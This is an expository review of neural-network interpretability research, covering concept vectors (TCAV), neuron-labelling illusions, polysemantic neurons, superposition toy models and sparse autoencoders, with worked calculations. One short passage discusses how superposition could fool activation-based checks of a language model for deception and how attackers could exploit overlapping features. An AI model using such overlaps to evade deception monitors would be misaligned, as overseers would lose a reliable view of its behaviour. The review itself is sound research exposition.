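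Units detect concepts better than random directions do, as the rotation test showed, but for most concepts a chosen direction is better still. This comparison has two limits. The pixel-marking score covered only pictures that contained the concept, so it did not penalize a detector for marking pixels in other pictures. The classification task did include pictures without the concept, but it produced different directions. The concepts closest to "dog" were "cat" and "horse" when the task was marking pixels, but "muzzle" and "paw" when it was classifying pictures. The direction found for "dog" in AlexNet's last layer therefore depends on the method used to find it.

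Net2Vec is also purely a decoding method and does not test whether the network uses the directions it finds.

### TCAV: from examples to a concept vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined decoding with a test of the network's output in a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and records the activations that both sets produce in one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. This is essentially how researchers now build the probes that monitor language models.

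The next step is to find out how the network's score for "zebra" changes when the activations move slightly along that direction. Let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations for picture *x*, *h* the score that the rest of the network computes from them, and *v* the CAV scaled to length 1. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = lim_{ε→0} [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

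In a layer with two neurons, if *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one zebra picture is (2, −1), then *S* is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. It is positive, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class for which this happens:

TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

If 85 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive *S*, the score is 0.85. The score depends only on the sign of *S*, so a concept with a tiny but consistently positive effect can score 1.

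Any set of pictures produces a CAV, so a CAV can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each concept's CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) traces the differences between runs to the choice of random pictures and the randomness in training the classifier that produces the CAV.

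The t-test cannot detect a badly chosen set of examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the classifier had learned from its examples to recognize suits as much as chief executives.

To check TCAV against a known answer, they trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption written at the bottom. In one network's training data the caption was always correct, and in the others a random word replaced it at different rates. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which each had learned, they tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly.

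For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture had the higher TCAV score in each. For cucumbers, the networks trained on less reliable captions were more accurate without captions and had higher TCAV scores for the picture. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, for two of the networks. People correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

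### Labels that change with the data

All of these methods use a particular set of inputs to name a unit or direction, and the name may not fit other inputs, even from the same dataset. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, removed every unit of ResNet-50 in turn and measured the effect on each ImageNet picture. The 0.2% of pictures with the highest activations for a unit accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for about 31%. One unit responded to snow and skiing at high activations but to dog-like animals at lower ones.

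Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's label could also change completely from one dataset to another. They studied BERT, an early transformer language model, using 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions posted on Quora, online novels, Wikipedia and a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers BERT's last layer produces at the marker that opens the text and treated each number as a neuron.

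Among the Quora questions, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the sentences that most activated it described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a clear label that seemed well supported.

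To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Random directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons, similar to what Szegedy and colleagues had found with pictures of digits. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

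Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from the four datasets lie in different regions, and within each region sentences about similar things lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic, whatever the direction represents, and the topic differs between datasets. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since they differed widely in how many they found.

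They did find some directions that kept their meaning. They tested pairs of a neuron and a common token, and in 1.9% of them the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four datasets. If the order were random, this would happen in fewer than one in ten million pairs. But a change in a token's frequency is weak evidence that the neuron detects a concept, and the top ten sentences would probably not reveal the change.

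The experiment provides little evidence about whether neurons in general are better than directions. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there was no strong reason to expect them to do better than random directions. The neurons inside BERT's MLP layers might have done better. The experiment also did not test directions learned from labelled examples, such as CAVs.

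Such directions can also track a concept only in the region that one dataset occupies. Bolukbasi and colleagues call these dataset-level directions, as distinct from global directions, which track the concept everywhere. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that explanations of the same vision model differed greatly depending on the labelled dataset used to produce them. Repeating TCAV 500 times would not reveal that a direction is dataset-level, because every run uses the same examples of the concept. Researchers have to test the direction on examples from a different source.

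## 2020 to 2022: polysemantic neurons and the theory of superposition

Many of the neurons in the earlier experiments detected one concept imperfectly. Other neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, and between 2020 and 2022 researchers developed a theory of why such neurons exist.

### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. After thousands of hours, they believed that the typical neuron has an understandable meaning. Their best-supported examples were neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle. As they rotated a picture of a curve, one of these neurons gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle began responding. They also set the weights for curve detection by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved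 much like the originals.

Some neurons did not fit this pattern. Neuron 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To test whether it was detecting some subtle property that all three share, the researchers used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the researchers concluded that the neuron has several separate triggers. They called such neurons polysemantic.

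*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of polysemantic neurons back to the 2016 work that described a unit for yellow dogs and bathtubs. These neurons were a serious obstacle for Olah and colleagues, who wanted to explain how a network computes by reading the weights between its neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine these separately.

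One circuit suggested that polysemantic neurons can arise when a network mixes features it had already separated. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally pure car neuron. Instead, the car neuron's strongest connections seemed to spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The network already had a clean car detector, so the mixing did not seem to come from a failure to tell cars from dogs.

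Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still tell dogs from cars as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture. Their evidence was one circuit, which they interpreted from its weights. They did not report testing whether removing the dog neurons made the network worse at recognising cars. In late 2026, researchers reinterpreted the InceptionV1 evidence.

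### Neurons that join related things

A neuron can respond to inputs that look very different without being polysemantic, if the inputs share a concept. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found such a neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. It responds to photographs of spiders, pictures of the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. These inputs have almost no pixels in common, but all have an obvious connection to spiders.

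OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that most neurons in the version of CLIP it studied were readily interpretable. One neuron responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding that string to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

Researchers rely partly on their own judgement to decide whether the things a neuron responds to are related. CLIP has an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America and a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism. Both reflect associations in the training data rather than the definitions of the words. A researcher who did not know about such an association might call the neuron polysemantic.

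CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's team could not find a San Francisco neuron. The concept also did not seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city". The team suggested that a direction, or some more complicated structure, might carry it.

### A network that has to choose

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether training produces superposition. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so they built tiny networks and chose the features themselves.

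Each input *x* is a list of *n* feature values. Each value is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

The column *W*ᵢ is the direction that stands for feature *i*. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of *h* with that same direction, adds a bias *b*ᵢ and applies ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance *I*ᵢ for each feature:

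*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)²

With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were:

| Sparsity | What the network stored |
|---|---|
| 0% (every feature always active) | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | All five, as a pentagon |

A network without the ReLU stores only the *m* most important features, however sparse they are. With a ReLU, it can store more. For example, it can store two features, each either 0 or 1, in one dimension as *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. The features point in opposite directions, so a positive *h* means feature 1 is active and a negative *h* means feature 2 is. ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*) recover both features except when both are active, because *h* is then 0 and so are both outputs.

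If two features share a dimension and each is independently active with probability *p*, both are active with probability *p*², and the expected squared error is 2*p*². A network that stores only feature 1 and always outputs 0 for feature 2 has an expected error of *p*. At *p* = 0.05, sharing gives an error of 0.005, against 0.05 for the dedicated dimension. At *p* = 0.8, sharing is worse, at 1.28 against 0.8. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how much the result depends on the readout method. However rare the features are, the best linear readout of *h* explains only half of each feature's variance, so a linear probe that performs badly is weak evidence that a feature is missing.

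For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues looked at inputs with a single active feature, which make up most of the non-empty inputs when features are very sparse. If that feature has the value 1, the loss is

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖*W*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)²

The first sum is the error from failing to recover the active feature. The second is the error from interference, meaning false readings of absent features. If two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative and the ReLU removes the interference. A negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. Without the ReLU, any overlap adds to the loss, and storing an extra feature never lowers the total loss.

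The networks switched sharply between dropping a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of features per dimension tended to stay at one or two over wide ranges of sparsity. At two, the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The networks tended to put features that often occurred together at right angles, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. This agrees with the earlier guess about cars and dogs.

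None of these networks has a privileged basis, because rotating *h* and *W* together doesn't change the output. They show how directions can share a space, but little about neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which makes each hidden number a neuron. They trained one with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, which could now be negative. If features didn't share neurons, each absolute value would take two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features.

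When every feature was always active, each neuron represented one feature. When each feature was active 3% of the time, the most important features still had their own neurons, while a few highly polysemantic neurons represented the less important ones. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. If large models behave the same way, a rare property that matters little to the training objective is the least likely to have its own neuron. Some safety hazards may well be properties of this kind.

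Many of the neurons in between had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The inputs that activate such a neuron most would all contain its main feature, and its other features would appear only at lower activations. The ResNet-50 unit that responded to snow at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones fits this pattern.

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon illustrates how features in superposition interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon with five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs. For simplicity, we can treat each feature as either 0 or 1. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.309, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.809.

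Let each direction have a squared length of 1.447 and each output a bias of −0.447. An active feature then adds 1.447 to its own output and 1.447 × 0.309 = 0.447 to the output of each neighbour. It adds 1.447 × (−0.809) = −1.171 to each of the other two. After adding the bias and applying ReLU, the network reports:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
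| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because the bias cancels its overlap with neighbouring features and the extra length of its vector makes up for the bias. When features 1 and 3 are both active, each reduces the other's output. Output 1 receives 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which ReLU turns into 0, and the same happens to output 3. Feature 2, which lies between them, is absent, but its output is 0.447 because it receives 0.447 from each of them and the bias cancels only one of these contributions.

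Interference can therefore cause both misses and false alarms. If the five features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, output 1 is 0 on about 9% of the inputs that contain feature 1. About 4.5% of the inputs that make output 1 positive do not contain feature 1. The bias also distorts weak signals. A feature with a value of 0.5 would produce an output of 0.28, and one with a value below 0.31 would produce 0. The feature values in the actual experiment ranged from 0 to 1, so no choice of length and bias could have recovered all of them exactly.

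Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition could mislead someone who checks a language model for deception by comparing its activations with those recorded during known examples. The activations may be similar only because directions for unrelated features overlap with the direction for deception. An attacker could also exploit these overlaps by changing many other features slightly until the interference adds up. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

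### How many directions fit

With only two dimensions, even neighbouring directions in the pentagon overlap considerably. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions that are nearly at right angles to one another.

A random direction spreads its length over all *d* dimensions, so its cosine with any fixed direction is typically about 1/√*d*. The share of directions whose cosine with the fixed one is above some small number *ε* is at most e^(−*dε*²/2), which shrinks exponentially as *d* grows. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, describes how this lets many nearly orthogonal directions fit in the same space. The method is to choose a direction, discard every direction whose cosine with it is above *ε* or below −*ε*, and repeat with those that remain. Each choice rules out at most a share 2e^(−*dε*²/2) of all directions, so at least ½e^(*dε*²/2)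 directions fit.

For *ε* = 0.1, every pair of directions must be between about 84 and 96 degrees apart. In 2,000 dimensions the formula guarantees about 11,000 such directions, and in 4,000 dimensions about 240 million. In 1,000 dimensions it guarantees only 74, which is useless because 1,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular.

Small overlaps still add up when many features are active. Suppose features are 0 or 1, every direction has length 1, and the cosine between any two directions is between −0.1 and 0.1. With five active features, the dot product of the layer's activation vector with a feature's direction is at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 if that feature is absent and at least 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 if it is active. A cut-off at 0.55 always separates the two cases, even if the layer can represent 240 million features. With 50 active features, the interference could reach 5, and a correct reading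 would no longer be guaranteed. Sparsity makes recovery possible because it limits how many overlaps can add up on one input.

The number of dimensions a layer needs also depends on how its features are read. Shi and colleagues review results for layers in which up to *k* features can be active at once. The number of dimensions needed grows almost as fast as *k*² if one fixed linear map must read every possible combination, but only about in proportion to *k* if the method searches for the smallest set of features that would explain the activations. The second result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and it holds only if the features have suitable directions. No method can distinguish two combinations that produce the same activations, as the empty input and the input with all five features do in the pentagon.

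The exponential count also assumes that the number of active features stays fixed as the total grows. If each feature is instead active on a fixed share of inputs, adding features increases interference. For that case, Elhage and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of features, and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. It rises as features become rarer, by a factor of nearly seven when the share falls from 1% to 0.1%.

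### Superposition and polysemanticity can occur separately

Superposition is the claim that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. It is one explanation of polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. Researchers often use the two words as if they meant the same thing. Chan thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial fraction of polysemantic neurons, but there are other explanations.

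The features may be perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons, like the "dog" direction in the example with four pictures. Each neuron then responds to several features. Shi and colleagues point out that this is not superposition, because rotating the axes can give each feature its own axis without losing information. Chan describes how a network might come to represent features this way. To multiply two numbers *x* and *y*, it can compute (*x* + *y*)²/4 and (*x* − *y*)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. Neurons that help compute these squares respond when either *x* or *y* is large, so they look polysemantic, although the layer represents only two quantities.

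Chance can also make a neuron polysemantic. A network's weights are random before training, so one neuron may happen to be the best starting point for both "dog" and "car". Training can then strengthen both connections, even if another neuron is free. Lecomte and colleagues (reviewed by Shi and colleagues) showed this in simplified networks with enough neurons for every feature. Noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations could keep the accidental sharing in place.

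A neuron may also represent a single concept that people do not recognise. In the discussion of Chan's article, a commenter imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. Activation along this direction rises when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic. Researchers can make a similar mistake with language models because of the categories they choose. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of superposition can fail to distinguish several concepts from several senses of one word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may only be detecting the word.

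Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. The residual stream can hold more features than it has dimensions, but it has no privileged basis and therefore no neurons to be polysemantic. Superposition can even occur in a single neuron if its activation can be negative, as it can in the gated neurons of many language models. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 1 for dog heads facing left and −1 for dog heads facing right. It stores two features in one dimension, just as *x*₁ − *x*₂ did, but anyone who examined it would call it a dog neuron rather than polysemantic.

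What researchers can do about polysemantic neurons depends on the cause. If a layer has no more features than neurons and the features are perpendicular, some rotation of the axes gives each feature its own axis. Under superposition no rotation can do that, because there are more features than axes, so researchers have to look for a larger set of overlapping directions. Chan notes that much of the work on "disentangling" neural networks assumes a small number of important variables, so it may solve only the easier case, without superposition.

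### From toy networks to real ones

The toy networks show that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the network's dimensions. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. The networks are also useful for testing methods of finding features, because their true features are known.

The toy models in "Toy Models of Superposition" cannot show how many features a real network has, or that its features are directions, because Elhage and colleagues chose the number of features and assumed that each was a direction. They thought of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. On that view, whether a concept has its own neuron depends partly on the size of the network.

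Elhage and colleagues found that their results match earlier observations of real networks. Clean and polysemantic neurons occur in the same layer, and polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are more complex and presumably rarer. But superposition is not the only possible explanation for these observations. Chan points out that rare features seldom interfere with each other, so training puts little pressure on the network to separate them, even if it has enough neurons for all of them. Rarer features should therefore lead to more polysemantic neurons with or without superposition.

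The results also depend on training details. Redwood Research found that changing the activation function made the boundaries between dropping, sharing and dedicating quite different. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the degree of superposition in similar toy networks by adjusting weight decay, a standard setting that affects how large the weights grow.

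The choice of loss can matter as much. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained networks with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it approximated ReLU for all 100, using five to seven neurons for each feature. Language models use a different training loss, so neither result necessarily applies to them.

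Some evidence from language models fits a prediction of the theory. If a network of width *m* represents its features as random-looking directions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/*m*. Liu and colleagues argue that the part of the loss caused by interference should shrink at the same rate as *m* grows. In openly available language models, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues caution that this match does not identify the mechanism. The comparison treats individual tokens as the features and examines the model's final output matrix, so it provides little evidence about the neurons in earlier layers.

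To test superposition directly in a real network, researchers would have to find the features in one layer and show that it holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw two basic ways to find them. One was to train models without superposition, which they did in the toy networks by penalizing activations, though this raised the loss. The other was to leave the model alone and search its activations for more directions than there are neurons, as researchers soon began to do with sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues expected this search to take a huge amount of computation, perhaps with a thousand times as many directions as neurons or more, and nobody would know in advance how many features to look for.

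## 2023 to 2024: sparse autoencoders replace neurons as the unit

By 2023, language models were good enough to write and check descriptions of neurons, so researchers could test hundreds of thousands of neurons. The descriptions fit most neurons poorly, and many researchers began studying directions instead.

### Neurons in language models

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the test of predicting activations from a description. It used GPT-4 to study neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), GPT-4 received the 20 passages, out of 50,000, that most activated a neuron, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A second GPT-4 used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages.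 The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

OpenAI's summary of the work reports that the vast majority of the explanations for the model's 307,200 neurons scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of these neurons as "not very interesting". The method also did worse on larger models.

The team then searched for directions that were easier to explain. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to better fit the activations predicted from the explanation, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. Because the search optimised this score, the result shows that explainable directions exist but not that the model uses them.

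Even a high score did not guarantee a good explanation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the test phrases that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the text it responded to fitted the explanation. (This report calls these figures recall and precision respectively; Huang and colleagues swap the two names.) For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". They counted any activation above zero as a response, a strict standard because very weak activations may matter little to the model.

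They also showed how a wrong explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake.

Their causal test swapped activations between inputs. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and places. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as random neurons, except on the number tasks, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked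 the concept had a much larger effect, so the weak results were partly due to the explanations. But even these neurons were effective only when hundreds were swapped together, and the team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from concepts instead of neurons and got a more mixed result. They trained sparse probes, which read at most *k* neurons, to detect over 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a probe can detect a property with *k* = 1, a single neuron tracks that property closely.

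Some properties had a dedicated neuron. One neuron was active almost only on French text, and another responded to the word "return" only in Go code. In the smallest model, which had about 12,000 neurons, setting a French neuron to zero made predictions of French text 8% worse and barely affected other text. In the largest, which had about 524,000, removing one neuron made them only 0.2% worse.

Other properties were spread across several neurons, especially in the early layers. No single neuron reliably detected the phrase "social security". Three neurons in one layer each responded to it, but they also responded to many unrelated phrases, including some that activated them more strongly. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. They believed this was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real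 language model.

However, a concept that needs several neurons is not necessarily in superposition. A model could represent "living female footballer" with one neuron that responds only to "living", one only to "female" and one only to "football". A neuron can also score well on a probe and still respond to more than one concept. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activations across a larger body of text. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the probe's data to affect the score.

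### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Probes can find only concepts for which someone has labelled examples. To find features without labels, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, first tried training models without superposition, as Elhage and colleagues had suggested. They gave up because neurons were still polysemantic in models where only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. Training can favour a neuron with two meanings because it gives a lower loss. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four kinds of input, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and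 the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

They turned instead to searching an ordinary model's activations for directions, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate small network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the model under study from a dictionary of directions. For an activation vector *x*, it computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant vector *b*_d, takes the dot product of the result with each row of *W*ₑ, adds a bias and applies ReLU to give one activation for each dictionary entry. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each column of *W*_d by the activation of its entry and sums the results to produce *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. Each column is a direction in the original layer, with one weight per neuron. Researchers usually call the entries "features", though an entry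 may not match anything the model uses.

Training minimises the average of

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation and so pushes most entries to zero. The columns of *W*_d must have length 1. Otherwise, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

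Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three entries. Let *x* be (3.2, 3.1) and *b*_d be (1, 1), so the encoder works with (2.2, 2.1). For simplicity, suppose each entry's encoder row equals its decoder column, and each encoder bias is −0.5:

| Entry | Direction | Dot product with (2.2, 2.1) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2.2 | 0 |

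Only entry 1 is active. The decoder returns (1, 1) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.5, 3.0), so the squared error is 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.5. With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.5 and the total loss is 3.0. Activations of 3 and 0.5 for the first two entries would rebuild *x* exactly, but the penalty would then be 3.5, so the loss is lower with fewer active entries and a small error.

After training, researchers look at the texts that activate entry 1. If nearly all are in French, they label the entry "French". The direction (0.6, 0.8) represents the concept, and neither neuron does so alone. To ablate the entry, they subtract 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) from *x*, which leaves (1.7, 1.1), and run the rest of the model on the result.

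The penalty also makes the activations too small. Entry 1 had a dot product of 3.0 but an activation of 2.5. A top-*k* SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest activations. With *k* = 1 and no encoder bias, entry 1 has an activation of 3.0, the decoder returns (2.8, 3.4), and the squared error falls to 0.25.

An entry's encoder row and decoder column may differ, giving it one direction for detecting the concept and another for writing it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, forced the two to be equal. Bricken and colleagues let them differ, and found that the encoder rows of similar entries tilted away from each other, which helped the SAE tell the concepts apart. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated their work, measured a median cosine similarity of only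 0.5 between the two directions. Watching for a concept and steering with it may therefore require different directions.

### 512 neurons and 4,096 entries

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 entries.

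One entry responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the entry. This share rose from 25% when the entry was barely active to 98% at high activations. No neuron was nearly as specific to Arabic script, which appeared in only one of the texts across all the neurons' top-20 lists. The neuron whose activations best matched the entry's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The entry's direction had weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude were negative.

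The researchers checked that the model used this direction. Ablating the entry made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding several entries at high values, one at a time, made the model write text that matched their labels. The method did not guarantee these results, because the SAE learned only from activations, without information about their effect on the output. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a very similar Arabic entry, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two entries' activations.

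The Arabic entry was chosen because it was easy to test. To assess typical entries and neurons, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored a random sample without knowing which were which. For each unit, he saw texts from across its full range of activations and the tokens it made more likely. The score, out of 14, combined his confidence in an interpretation, how well the texts and tokens fitted it, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for the entries and 0 for the neurons, meaning that he could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron.

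Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the MLP's improvement to prediction. The number of entries for a concept depended on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary of 512 entries had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, including one that responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

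Nanda's replication compared the entries with the neurons of a similar one-layer model. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of the entries, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons. These directions are much less sparse than the ones Net2Vec found for objects in AlexNet, which needed only a small share of the units.

### Was the comparison fair to neurons?

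A gap between 0 and 12 is hard to attribute to one rater's taste, but some features of the experiment favoured the SAE, starting with the size of the model. The theory of superposition predicts that a network with only 512 neurons, trained on text of every kind, will have to use each neuron for many concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models use fewer neurons per concept on average, and even the smallest model they tested had over 20 times as many neurons as this one. But the evidence on size is mixed, because Bills and colleagues got lower scores for the neurons of larger models.

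The dictionary also had eight times as many entries as the layer had neurons, so each entry could cover a narrower range of text, which is easier to describe. On randomly chosen text, the average entry was inactive on 88% of tokens and the average neuron on 54%, so a neuron's description had to account for activity on many more tokens. Bricken and colleagues also left out 460 entries that were never or almost never active, but did not filter the neurons this way.

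*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) compared 256 neurons in an early layer of ResNet-50, a vision network, with 256 directions, so the directions had no advantage in numbers. The directions came from K-means, which groups similar activation vectors into clusters, and the centre of each cluster gave one direction. An automatic measure of visual similarity compared the five pictures that most strongly activated each neuron or direction. The pictures were more alike for the directions than for the neurons. Directions from a sparse autoencoder also beat the neurons, though by less.

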